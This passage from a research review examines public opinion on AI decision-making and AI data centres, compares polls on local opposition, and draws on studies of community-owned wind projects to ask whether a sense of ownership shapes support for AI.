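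Satisfaction depended mainly on winning. Who or what had made the decision mattered mostly to the losers, and the most satisfied losers were those who believed that the unexplained algorithm had selected the best option. Losers were less satisfied with the explained algorithm, which took everyone's votes into account. People may find it easier to lose to a calculation than to their neighbours, or "the best option" may simply have sounded reassuring. In an online experiment with 929 people on AI systems that allocate resources, the psychologist Pfeuffer similarly found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought the AI was fair.

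Yet *Do we want to be governed by algorithms?*, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo's summary of the Spanish project, reports that respondents asked about AI in general ranked it last among ways of making public decisions, behind elected representatives, experts and public participation. Germans seem to hold similar views. In a survey cited by Lünich and colleagues, only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. Someone's general opinion of AI does little to predict how they will react to a particular result, just as people who dislike AI art may still pick an AI picture as their favourite.

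There is even less research on the design of physical things. Chong and Yang (2023), in *AI vs. Human*, asked 205 people how well an AI would meet 16 goals in designing a bicycle. Participants expected it to do worse than a human designer on most of them, particularly the goals that depend on the rider. This fits the idea that people trust machines more with function than with taste, but the participants weren't shown a bicycle, and expectations from 2023 may have little relevance to current AI. *The Role of Urban Designers in the Era of AIGC* (2024) describes a study in which 160 people scored AI designs for street gardens, made with varying amounts of help from a human designer. Because the designs differed, the scores measure how good the gardens looked rather than how people respond to knowing that AI drew them.

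Governments aren't waiting for better evidence before bringing AI into planning. In June 2026 the British housing ministry (MHCLG) announced a prototype that helps planning officers process applications, described in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). In the announcement, reposted by UKPOL, the head of the AI company Faculty expects the tool to halve approval times for simple renovations, "with humans retaining final sign off". One local consultation, Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Public and stakeholder consultation on the use of artificial intelligence in planning*, had a focus group of ten members of the public, three of them councillors.

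The University of Cambridge's *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, a broader discussion with the British public, concluded that people welcome AI for routine administration but do not want it to make decisions that directly affect people's lives. A decision on a loft conversion could fall into both categories, since it is routine for the council but directly affects a neighbour who will lose afternoon sun.

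### How American opinion of data centres changed

Polls on data centres have produced different results because pollsters asked different questions, not because opposition surged and then fell back. In a November 2025 survey by Harvard and MIT, reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, about 40% of Americans supported a data centre in their area and 32% opposed one. Four months later Gallup found 71% against, and in the summer another survey found 61% against.

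In March 2026 Gallup asked whether people favoured or opposed "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed and 27% in favour. Almost everyone took a side, but when the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centres, a quarter or more did. Its report, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), puts opposition at 49% in February and March, when Gallup's figure was 71%, and at 61% in June and July.

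To make the polls easier to compare, the last column of the table leaves out everyone who did not take a side. It includes figures from Change Research, which polls registered voters online, in *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), and from the University of Virginia, in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Against | For | Against, among those who took a side |
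|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| November 2025 | Harvard and MIT | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| June 2026 | National Security Institute | 65% | Under 20% | Over 76% |
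| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 61% | 14% | 81% |

On this measure, the three polls from the spring of 2026 gave almost the same result, though they had appeared to differ by 22 points. Opposition has also clearly risen, and two of the pollsters found the increase by repeating their own questions. The calculation assumes that people in the middle would split like everyone else if they had to choose, which may not be quite true.

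The Harvard and MIT poll fits less well, because Change Research found 20 points more opposition only a month later. Registered voters may differ from other adults, but the other facilities included in a survey could also affect the answers. The Harvard and MIT survey also asked about a petrochemical facility, a car factory and an e-commerce warehouse, and a data centre may seem mild next to a petrochemical facility. *Most Americans don't want an AI data centre next door*, from The Next Web, describes a Redfin survey of 4,000 people in May 2026 that also covered several kinds of building and found only 53% against. However, this is only a possible explanation, because Gallup asked about a nuclear power plant in the same survey as data centres and still found high opposition to data centres.

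Voters were more opposed to data centres closer to home. In a Change Research survey in April 2026, 53% opposed building them in the country as a whole, 65% in their own community and about 74% near their home. Mentioning AI made little difference. Change Research told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI and told others only that they store and process data. National opposition was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, and the two groups gave almost the same answers about local sites.

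Many people formed their opinions recently. In January 2026, a quarter of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had heard nothing about data centres. Data centres have since become a subject of national debate. New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones, and the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion.

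### What opponents object to

Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the November 2025 survey, wanted to know whether electricity prices explain opposition to data centres, as many politicians assume. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that 66% of the 1,000 respondents thought a data centre would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution. But nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth.

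People who thought a data centre would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When Ansolabehere also accounted for what people expected on pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of life in their community, that link weakened by about half. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. (Axios put it at twice as important as electricity prices.)

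This is good evidence that bills don't fully explain the opposition, but it doesn't show that concerns about quality of life cause it. Asking whether a data centre would make a community a worse place to live is close to asking whether people want one there, and someone who already opposes it will probably say yes to the first question. Higher bills also worsen quality of life, so an analysis that separates the two may underestimate the effect of prices.

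E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* reports that support for a local data centre halved when pollsters said it would mean paying $10 more a month for energy.

Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22% also mentioned quality of life, 20% living costs, 16% pollution and 14% a generally negative view of AI. Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55% of them mentioned jobs.

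Few people bring up AI unprompted, but more select it when they see it on a list. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% of 1,000 adults said they would think about energy or water prices if a company proposed a data center nearby, 43.7% about AI taking jobs, and 36.5% about AI changing society for the worse. Respondents could tick as many boxes as they liked, so the list probably overstates how much AI matters to them. An open question probably understates it, because people give the first reason that comes to mind.

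Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects. University of Virginia researchers later reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. People seemed to judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but to judge the AI industry as a whole when considering a data centre.

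Each conclusion could have been right at the time. In November 2025 fewer people had taken a side, and many may have seen a data centre as just another large building. Some later polls support the Virginia interpretation. In August 2026 the technology think tank ITIF found that a majority of Americans supported building data centres if they were for online banking or video streaming (*Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, 2026). Change Research's wording test is consistent with this if most people now assume that a data centre is for AI unless told otherwise. But people already use online banking and streaming, and respondents may have imagined smaller buildings that need less power.

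The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data centre with and without AI safety rules. The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition was 57% without the rules and 38% with them. Rules for AI models don't reduce a data centre's noise or water use, so the drop suggests that part of the opposition is about AI. However, any promise might make a data centre more acceptable. Testing a third version with an unrelated promise, such as a new sports hall, would help distinguish between these explanations.

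Promises about local effects seem to raise support too. In *What's in It for Me?*, Sagatelova and Becker (2026) found that 43% of respondents favoured and 41% opposed a data centre in their state if it would use no water and pass on no costs. That is far more support than most polls found in 2026, although a data centre in the same state may be hundreds of miles from the respondent.

### What it would take to change people's minds

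In a June 2026 survey of more than 3,200 adults by University of Virginia researchers, 2,642 opposed a local data centre or had no opinion. The researchers asked these people to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, then asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project.

The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only a payment of more than $1 million. The median rose with income: $10,000 in households earning under $75,000, $25,000 in those earning up to $150,000, and $50,000 in those earning more. Richer people may not object more strongly, but a given sum matters less to them, so the amount someone asks for isn't a good measure of how much they dislike the project.

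The researchers calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. The payment would win over about half of the non-supporters, who made up roughly 82% of the sample, raising support from about 18% to 59%. A company that needed only a bare majority could offer less.

Real negotiations would probably produce different prices. Nobody had to pay or give up anything, and someone who imagines bargaining with a rich company has good reason to start with a high price. The question had no safeguard against this, such as the random price in Abel and Johnson's story experiment. It was also about when people would *say* they supported the data centre, so someone could take the money and still dislike it.

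Still, supporters seem to change their minds for much less money than opponents do. Adding $10 a month to electricity bills was enough to halve support, and those payments would take more than 80 years to reach $10,000.

The same researchers then ran an experiment on what companies could spend money on instead of rebates. They asked people for their view of a data centre, randomly assigned them to one of four conditions to test different kinds of local investment, and asked again afterwards to measure how much each person's view had changed. The institute's October overview describes this design but does not report which investment changed the most people's views. The design's weakness is that people who answer the same question twice within minutes can guess that the researchers expect a change. Comparing the four groups with each other, rather than each group with its own earlier answers,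 removes most of that problem.

Other research on local benefits is weaker. The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, tested several offers on voters. Electricity grid upgrades did best (a net gain of 33 points), followed by community benefits (28 points). But these results rely on voters' own reports of what would persuade them, and people are often wrong about that.

Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, pay so much tax that school spending has nearly doubled while homeowners' tax rates have fallen, according to The Next Web. Some towns negotiate community benefit agreements, contracts that set out what a developer owes the local area. The Federation of American Scientists searched for these agreements and found only one about data centres that both sides had fully executed and posted publicly. According to its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, this agreement,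 in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, covers water, energy, noise and money for public works, among other things. A single agreement can't show whether such contracts change what residents think.

### Whether the opposition is about credit or ownership

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of how people respond to crediting AI with achievements. Pollsters asked about the buildings and their effects, not about who deserves credit for what the computers inside produce. Noise, utility bills, water use and distrust of the companies could explain much of the opposition even if everyone were happy to credit AI with discoveries.

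The Annenberg survey is the most useful here because it covered both data centres and AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share of people expecting AI to affect the country negatively stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI was 68% both times. Worsening views of AI therefore do not explain the rise in opposition to data centres.

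Among people who used AI most often, 60% opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. But the frequent users were much less likely to expect AI to affect the country badly (29%, compared with 54% of non-users).

A stable opinion of AI could still partly explain the opposition. If people had been wary of AI for years but only recently learned what the buildings were for, opposition would rise without anyone thinking less of AI. People who distrust the industry also have more say over data centres than over the release of a new model, because they can vote on data centres or ask the county to refuse a permit. This explanation would fit the Virginia experiment as well as the Annenberg survey.

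Even then, people would be objecting to an industry rather than to the idea that AI can achieve something. Someone can welcome a drug that AI discovered and still not want to live near a data center. In the Annenberg survey, medical research was the only one of 13 areas where more people expected AI to have a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%).

Felt ownership may explain local opposition to AI infrastructure better than credit does, though nobody seems to have measured this. Residents who think of the river and the farmland as "ours" might want to keep outsiders out, as Nijs and colleagues' participants did, and might resent a distant company that wants to use both, even if it promised cheap electricity. But a resident who feels no such ownership and just dislikes noise would also tell a pollster they oppose the project.

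Researchers could separate feelings of ownership from practical concerns by asking residents how far the local land and water feel like "ours", then checking whether the answers predict opposition among people who expect the same noise, bills and water use. They could also describe the same data centre and the same payments to all residents, but vary whether a technology company or the town owns it, as some towns own their wind turbines. If support were higher when the town was the owner, money and noise could not explain the difference.

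## Ownership and local support: evidence from wind and other energy projects

Studies of wind farms offer some evidence on whether residents would accept a data centre more readily if their own town owned it. Like data centres, turbines change the view, make noise and often earn money for people who live elsewhere. Some communities own their turbines while others live near turbines owned by a company, and researchers have compared the residents' attitudes. A few have also measured whether people feel that a project is "ours". The comparison with AI is loose because some people expect AI to take their jobs, which few expect of wind turbines.

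### Two plans for an Irish town

Lanesborough is a town in the Irish Midlands, a region that long depended on digging peat for fuel and is now moving to renewable energy. Međugorac and Schuitema (2023), in *Why is bottom-up more acceptable than top-down?*, asked residents about two plans that people there were already debating. Government and industry wanted wind energy, which the company Bord na Móna would develop, while some local people wanted to rewet the peatlands and build a solar park.

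Residents found the local plan more acceptable. They also felt more collective psychological ownership of it and thought it suited the place better. In a mediation analysis, these two differences helped explain why they preferred it.

Nobody yet owned a share in either plan, so the study is unusually useful for separating the feeling of ownership from a financial stake. But residents may still have expected more jobs or income from one plan than from the other.

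However, the plans differed in technology as well as in who proposed them. A resident who dislikes the look of turbines would prefer the solar park no matter who proposed it, and might then be happier to call it "ours". To rule this out, researchers would have to describe the same solar park to everyone and vary only who proposed it.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. In *Why are bottom-up approaches to renewable energy more acceptable for communities*, a summary of the study, Međugorac and Schuitema write that feeling a plan is theirs leads people to think it suits the place, and therefore to accept it. But people might equally feel that a plan is theirs because they think it suits the place, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

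### Communities with and without a stake

A 2006 survey of 106 people compared the Scottish island of Gigha, where the community owned the wind farm, with the neighbouring Kintyre peninsula, where developers owned several. People on Gigha were consistently more positive about wind power, but the difference was one of degree, and majorities in both places liked the look of the turbines. The islanders had named theirs the Three Dancing Ladies, which suggests some affection but doesn't establish that they felt a sense of ownership.

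The gap was much larger in a comparison of two German towns. In Zschadraß, which had a locally owned wind project, 45% of residents had a positive view of more wind energy. In Nossen, where the project's owners came from elsewhere, 16% did, and a majority had a negative view. The figures come from a summary by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American group that argues for local ownership.

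For *What makes local energy projects acceptable?* (2022), Hogan, Warren and colleagues surveyed 318 people by post in three Scottish communities. One community owned its wind farm, one had a share through a co-operative, and one was near a privately owned wind farm. Residents of the two communities with a stake were more accepting of their local project and thought the planning had been fairer and the benefits and burdens better distributed. The co-operative did about as well as full community ownership.

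*Why does community ownership foster greater acceptance of renewable projects?* (2024), which appears to analyse the same survey, reports that 36% of residents near the private wind farm supported it and 46% did not, while a majority supported the community-owned one. But the community-owned wind farm's neighbours lived at least six miles from it, and most people in the other two places lived closer to their turbines. Distance could therefore explain some of the difference. It can't easily explain all of it, because the co-operative's neighbours were more accepting than the private wind farm's neighbours despite living about as close to their turbines.

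The more serious limit is that the survey covered only three wind farms, one for each type of owner. Interviewing more people in the same places would give a better estimate of how the places differ, but it would not show whether ownership is the reason. The comparisons between Gigha and Kintyre and between the two German towns have the same limit.

### Money, a fair say, less harm or a feeling of ownership

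Owning a wind farm could increase residents' support in at least four ways: it brings in money, can give them a fair say, may make the turbines bother them less, and may make the project feel like "ours". The 2024 analysis examined the first three. Residents rated their agreement with statements about their involvement in the planning, the fairness of the benefits, and harm to the scenery, birds and bats, house prices and tourism. The table shows which answers were directly linked to acceptance in each community.

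| Community | Owner | Strongest link with acceptance | Other direct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point and Sandwick | The community | A fair say | Less perceived harm |
| Dunvegan | Shared, through a co-operative | Fair benefits | A fair say, less perceived harm |
| Caithness | A private company | Less perceived harm | Fair benefits |

The wind farm in Point and Sandwick brought in about £900,000 a year, yet residents who thought the benefits were fairer were no more accepting of it once the analysis accounted for their other answers. The money may still have mattered, because income that benefits a whole community could make everyone more supportive without explaining why some residents are more supportive than others.

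The survey may overstate the importance of a fair say. It measured acceptance with two questions, one of which was whether residents approved of how the wind farm had been planned. Someone who felt excluded from the planning would naturally score low on both fair say and acceptance.

Perceived harm is also hard to separate from the other factors. In the two communities with a stake, people who felt fairly involved saw less harm from the turbines. Fair involvement may make turbines easier to live with, but people who don't mind turbines may also remember the planning as fairer.

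The Scottish analysis did not measure felt ownership. The Irish study did, but didn't compare it with money or a fair say. All four explanations are plausible, but these studies are not enough to rank them.

Records of objections add evidence of what people did to survey evidence of what they said. *Does local ownership matter?* (Brouwer, van Bergem and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen Dutch wind projects of broadly similar size and setting. Energy co-operatives owned all or part of nine, and commercial developers owned the other five outright. The median co-operative project took 58 months from the first plans to the start of construction and drew 22 formal objections, compared with 96 months and 60 objections for the median commercial project.

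The co-operatives went door to door and talked to residents at their kitchen tables. They also tended to offer fairer compensation. Permits and appeals took less time where compensation was fairer (a correlation of −0.76) and where developers shared more information (−0.67). Fourteen projects are too few to tell reliably which mattered more.

Projects did not always go more smoothly when the co-operative owned a larger share. Deil, where the co-operative owned 36%, took 45 months, while Kookepan, where it owned everything, took 67. Battenoord, where it owned half, drew 353 objections, the most of the fourteen projects. Perhaps commercial developers could get much of the benefit of shared ownership by consulting people earlier and paying them more fairly, without giving up ownership.

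### Whether ownership comes before support

In all these comparisons, local support could have led to ownership rather than resulted from it. A village that buys turbines, or has enough volunteers to start an energy co-operative, may already have liked wind power.

Danish law gave local people a chance to buy shares in new wind farms. In *Wind farm acceptance for sale?*, Johansen reports on a survey of almost 2,000 people during the 2015 bidding for wind farms near the coast. Most of those who might invest already supported the planned projects. Only people with money to spare could take part in the scheme.

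Offering shares did not end complaints about fairness either. *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* examines three Danish projects in depth and finds that residents were still commonly concerned about unfairness, even though Danish law offered both shares and compensation for lost property value.

Researchers can randomly vary the owner in a description of a wind farm, whereas real wind farms are hard to assign to villages at random. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between invented projects, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them. For *Do people prefer offshore to onshore wind energy?*, Linnerud, Dugstad and Rygg (2022) had 1,612 Norwegians make eight such choices each. The projects differed in location, turbine height, owner, use of the electricity and effect on household bills.

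Ownership mattered more than location. On average, people would accept an extra 465 kroner a month on their electricity bill for a local owner instead of an international one, about 31% of a typical bill of 1,500 kroner. They would accept an extra 240 kroner to move the turbines from land to far out at sea.

But a national owner was worth 400 kroner, nearly as much as a local one. Most of the preference for local ownership was therefore for keeping foreign investors out, and only about 65 kroner was for having an owner from the region. The "local" owner was a regional electricity company rather than the residents, so the experiment can't show how much people would value owning turbines with their neighbours.

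An experiment in Germany and Poland that Linnerud and colleagues describe provides better evidence than the village comparisons that ownership itself can increase support, because the researchers chose who would own the turbines. People were more willing to accept nearby turbines owned by a group of local citizens than ones owned by the municipality or an outside investor. The projects were imaginary, though, so nobody had to live beside them.

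The Norwegian experiment can't explain the preference either. Linnerud and colleagues suggest that people may want the jobs and tax revenue to stay in Norway, think it fair that those who bear the costs should benefit, or want control over their own energy. They did not ask participants which of these mattered, or whether wind as a resource felt like "ours". Participants also had to choose between two wind projects each time, so even someone who opposed all wind power had to pick one.

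### Compensation without ownership

If ownership increased support mainly through money, paying the neighbours should increase it nearly as much. For *Wind energy acceptability across five major economies*, Lindvall, Elwing and colleagues surveyed 8,654 people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in early 2023. Respondents rated a proposal for more turbines in their region from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), then rated the same proposal with some of the revenue going to people who lived near the turbines.

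Average support fell slightly, from 3.82 to 3.67. The share opposed to the proposal was 17% without compensation and 19% with it. Opponents and supporters moved in opposite directions, as the table shows.

| First answer | Average change with compensation |
|---|---|
| Strongly against | +0.68 |
| Somewhat against | +0.57 |
| Neither | +0.16 |
| Somewhat in favour | −0.17 |
| Strongly in favour | −0.57 |

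Lindvall and colleagues suggest that the offer may look like a bribe or crowd out the wish to act on climate change. The drop was largest among the strongest supporters in Germany, at 1.04 points.

Some of this pattern would appear even if compensation made no difference. People who answer 5 can only stay there or move down, and people who answer 1 can only stay there or move up, so those who answer a little carelessly will tend to move towards the middle the second time. Lindvall and colleagues reply that this can't fully explain the drop, because the drop is statistically significant and largest among the strongest supporters, but careless answers would also produce the largest drop in that group.

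The fall in the average is more convincing, because careless answers alone should leave it about the same, with some people moving to the top of the scale as others left it. So it is reasonable to conclude that a vague promise of compensation did not increase overall support. It is less certain that the promise put supporters off for moral reasons, because some may just have preferred the revenue to lower everybody's bills.

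Payments may still work in some cases. Most respondents had no turbines near their homes, and the question did not name a sum. Promises of local benefits have raised support for data centres in some polls. But a payment can be too small or come too late. At Bijvanck, one of the Dutch commercial projects, a member of a local action group told Brouwer and colleagues that the compensation "was a joke". Two or three of the 30 households offered the money turned it down on principle.

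### Ownership as a reason to resist

People may feel that they own the hillside where a project will stand, rather than the project itself. A stronger sense of ownership could then make them fight the project.

Owning something usually includes the right to decide what happens to it. Nijs and colleagues cite research in which even three-year-olds recognised the person who controlled the use of an object as its owner. In their own surveys and experiments, they found that a group that claims this right over a place may use it to keep outsiders out. The two experiments about an imaginary park were preregistered and had 886 participants in total, so they provide better evidence than most wind research that feelings of ownership have a causal effect. However, the park had no history and nobody stood to lose it.

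Fear of losing control seems to matter too. In *Losing what is OURS*, Nijs, Verkuyten and Martinovic studied 227 Dutch adolescents' reactions to intrusions on a hangout that belonged to a group of friends. The adolescents were more afraid of losing control of the place when others intruded, and those who were more afraid were also more inclined to mark the place as theirs and defend it. A developer who arrives with finished plans might provoke a similar reaction in a village, even if the turbines would do little harm there.

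*Collective Psychological Ownership and Reconciliation in Territorial Conflicts*, by Storz, Martinovic and colleagues, examined conflicts such as the one over Kosovo. People who claimed the territory for their own group were less supportive of reconciliation, but attachment to the territory was not linked to support in the same way.

In wind energy, attachment to a place has alone predicted resistance. In a Norwegian choice experiment, *Place attachment and preferences for land-based wind power* found that people who were more attached to a place wanted more compensation for a wind farm there and were more likely to reject the wind farm in every choice they were given. Attachment could matter more for wind farms than for peace agreements, because a wind farm changes the landscape and a peace agreement may not. But attached people often feel ownership as well, and the experiment did not separate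 the two.

Norway also shows how resistance of this kind can grow nationwide. Norwegians have kept their hydropower mainly in public ownership for more than a century, and the state took firm control of their oil. But by about 2020, foreign investors owned around 58% of the country's onshore wind power. Public support for onshore wind fell from 65% in 2018 to 33% in 2021. Turbines were also getting taller and wind farms larger, so the timing alone doesn't show that foreign ownership caused the decline.

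Better evidence comes from an experiment with 8,791 people in Norway, Britain, France and Germany. It varied who would own new energy projects (local actors, a state company, a private national company or foreign investors) and whether the electricity was for domestic use or export. Skogen (2026), in *Public Acceptance of Wind Power in Norway*, found that Norwegians objected to foreign ownership and exports more than people in the other three countries did. Opposition in Norway tended to depend on whether people supported economic protectionism and opposed European integration.

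Those attitudes resemble the hostility to the European Union that Nijs and colleagues linked to a sense of owning one's country. Among their British participants, this sense of ownership was more strongly linked to hostility to the EU and voting Leave on the left than on the right. Resistance based on ownership can therefore come from outside the nationalist right, and a developer can't assume that left-wing voters who like renewable energy will welcome a foreign owner.

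Whether a feeling of ownership helps or hinders a project may depend on who legally owns it. In *Whose energy systems?*, Međugorac (2024) compared users of three kinds of water supply in Ireland, each with a different form of legal ownership. The link between feeling that the system was "mine" or "ours" and accepting policies for managing it varied with who legally owned it. In Finland, Matilainen, Pohja-Mykrä and colleagues (2017) concluded from interviews about natural resources that feelings of ownership may contribute to successful co-operation as well as to conflict.

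In Lanesborough, residents who thought of the peatlands as theirs may have had a reason to welcome their neighbours' solar park and a reason to resent a company's turbines on the same land. Međugorac and Schuitema measured how strongly residents felt they owned the plans, but not how strongly they felt they owned the bog. Measuring both would have shown whether the people most protective of the land were also the keenest on the local plan. Skogen, in *Political Acceptance and Perceptions of the Clean Energy Transitions*, set out to test a similar idea in the four-country experiment by examining whether people with a stronger sense of collective ownership respond differently to national owners and to domestic use of the electricity.

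## Ownership, control and political support for AI

In the Irish town of Lanesborough, researchers asked residents both whether an energy plan felt like "ours" and whether they accepted it. A brief search of the web and of recent preprints on 6 December 2026 found no similar study of AI that measured both people's sense of ownership of AI, or of anything it had produced, and their views on AI policy. A longer search might find one. The nearest evidence so far comes from studies of related feelings, such as being in control of technology, being shut out of its benefits or deserving a share of its profits.

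### Control and connection

Control is one of the classic routes to psychological ownership, and collective ownership also depends on feeling part of a group. Researchers based mainly in Finland have used self-determination theory to study how similar feelings relate to attitudes to AI. The theory holds that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

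*Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 8,806 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in late 2022. In all six countries, people were more positive about AI if new technologies had made them feel closer to others or had not reduced their confidence. People who felt less autonomous were also more negative about AI in all six countries, but those who felt more autonomous were more positive only in Finland.

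*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of 11,259 technology users on six continents, conducted in autumn 2024. Relatedness predicted trust in AI and in the companies developing it in all twelve countries, even among people with equally favourable views of AI. Autonomy predicted more trust in AI in Finland, Ireland and Poland, less in South Africa, and no clear difference in the other eight.

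Connection (relatedness) therefore seems to matter more than control (autonomy), but the wording of the questions may explain part of this. Both surveys measured relatedness with favourable statements, such as that new technologies had helped people feel close to others, and autonomy with complaints, such as that new technologies "intrude in my life". People who readily agree with favourable statements about technology would score high on both relatedness and approval of AI, whatever they felt about autonomy.

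A separate Finnish survey by Bergdahl and colleagues supports this suspicion. Its questions about autonomy were mostly worded favourably, such as being able to influence how one uses new technologies. Autonomy correlated with positive views of AI at 0.45, compared with 0.06 among the Finns in the six-country survey. The samples and scales also differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that the international surveys understate the importance of control.

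The Finnish survey also followed 828 people from 2021 to 2022. When someone's sense of autonomy or relatedness rose, their opinion of AI tended to improve. This is better evidence than a single survey because it compares people with themselves, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same over a year, such as upbringing. But it can't show which change came first, and someone who starts to like AI may feel more in control of technology as a result.

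Neither team asked about policy, and their questions about needs concerned "new technologies" in general. If a grandmother feels closer to her family because of video calls, that doesn't show whether she feels that AI is hers or how she would vote on it.

### Trying AI for the first time

One experiment connected direct experience of AI with political views. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

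The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that people who used AI would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology, but neither happened. People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI was beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

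Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Their support for government-provided training rose clearly, and there was weaker evidence of a rise in support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. They placed themselves further to the left too, though perhaps only to be consistent with the policy answers they had just given.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI become more concerned about those who may lose. They did not preregister this explanation, and it fits men better than women. Men accounted for the whole rise in support for training, and women's support for unemployment benefits fell by about as much as men's rose.

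Even so, the experiment shows that using AI can make people want both fewer limits on it and more help for the workers it displaces, so "for" or "against" AI is too crude a description of their politics. Learning about risks may have a different effect. In an earlier experiment that Haslberger and colleagues describe, information about technological risks made people more supportive of slowing technological change, but not of compensating those who lose from it.

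The researchers did not ask whether participants felt the finished email was their own work. In other experiments, people who wrote with AI felt less ownership of the text. If that happened here too, participants warmed to AI, perhaps simply because it was useful, even though they felt less ownership of what they made with it. That would count against the idea that people must feel ownership before they support AI.

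The effect may also have faded. The researchers measured it within half an hour. In 2023, only 30% of the participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, and people who have since used AI every day for two years won't learn much about it from three office tasks.

### Domestic and foreign AI

People might also feel that AI is "ours" because their country built it, even if they have never used it. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* uses an analysis of social media and two experiments to examine whether the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. On social media, stories of national victimhood that began with sanctions on a domestic hardware company spread to discussions of a foreign AI system, while people discussed a domestic AI system in terms of breakthroughs and pride.

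In a preregistered experiment, messages about a foreign threat lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI system. Another experiment, like the label experiments on art, changed only the stated creator. The researchers described the same AI model, with the same performance, as the work of the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. They conclude that people judge AI partly by the country it represents.

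A person can be proud of a national AI company without expecting any say in what it does. To separate pride from ownership, researchers would have to ask both whether people are proud of the company's model and whether they think the nation should control it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) hints at such a wish for control. It surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between hypothetical sets of rules for AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

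China and the United States lead the world in AI, so their citizens may see it as a national asset and be less willing to share control of it. But two countries are too few to show this, and large powers may be wary of international rules on any subject. People can also prefer a domestic model to a foreign one while wanting strict limits on both.

### The feeling that AI is for other people

"It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, in a focus group about AI. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* presents this as a common feeling, citing a December 2025 survey of 2,774 UK adults. In the survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would mainly benefit the working or middle class. The survey also found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and that 65% said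 it was developing too fast, against 2% who said too slowly.

Neither Diane's remark nor the 68% figure shows that people want to regulate AI because they feel it isn't theirs. The remark is a quotation, not a survey question, and the figure measures a belief about who gets the money. Someone can believe that the rich will gain most from AI and still feel that a program they made with it is their own. People who felt included might also want strong laws if they worried about deepfakes or their children's safety.

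Differences between ethnic groups in the same survey suggest that many would.

| Answer | Ethnic minority respondents | White British respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI | 30% | 17% |
| Expect a positive impact on themselves | 25% | 11% |
| Think AI benefits working people | 18% | 9% |
| Trust the government on AI | 31% | 16% |
| Want strong regulation | 79% | 86% |

Respondents from ethnic minorities were about twice as likely to expect AI to help them or working people in general, yet their support for strong regulation was only 7 points lower. Feeling shut out may therefore add to the demand for regulation, but it can't explain most of it. The groups differ in many ways, including age and where they live, so this comparison is only a rough guide. A better test would compare people who expect to benefit with people who don't within each group.

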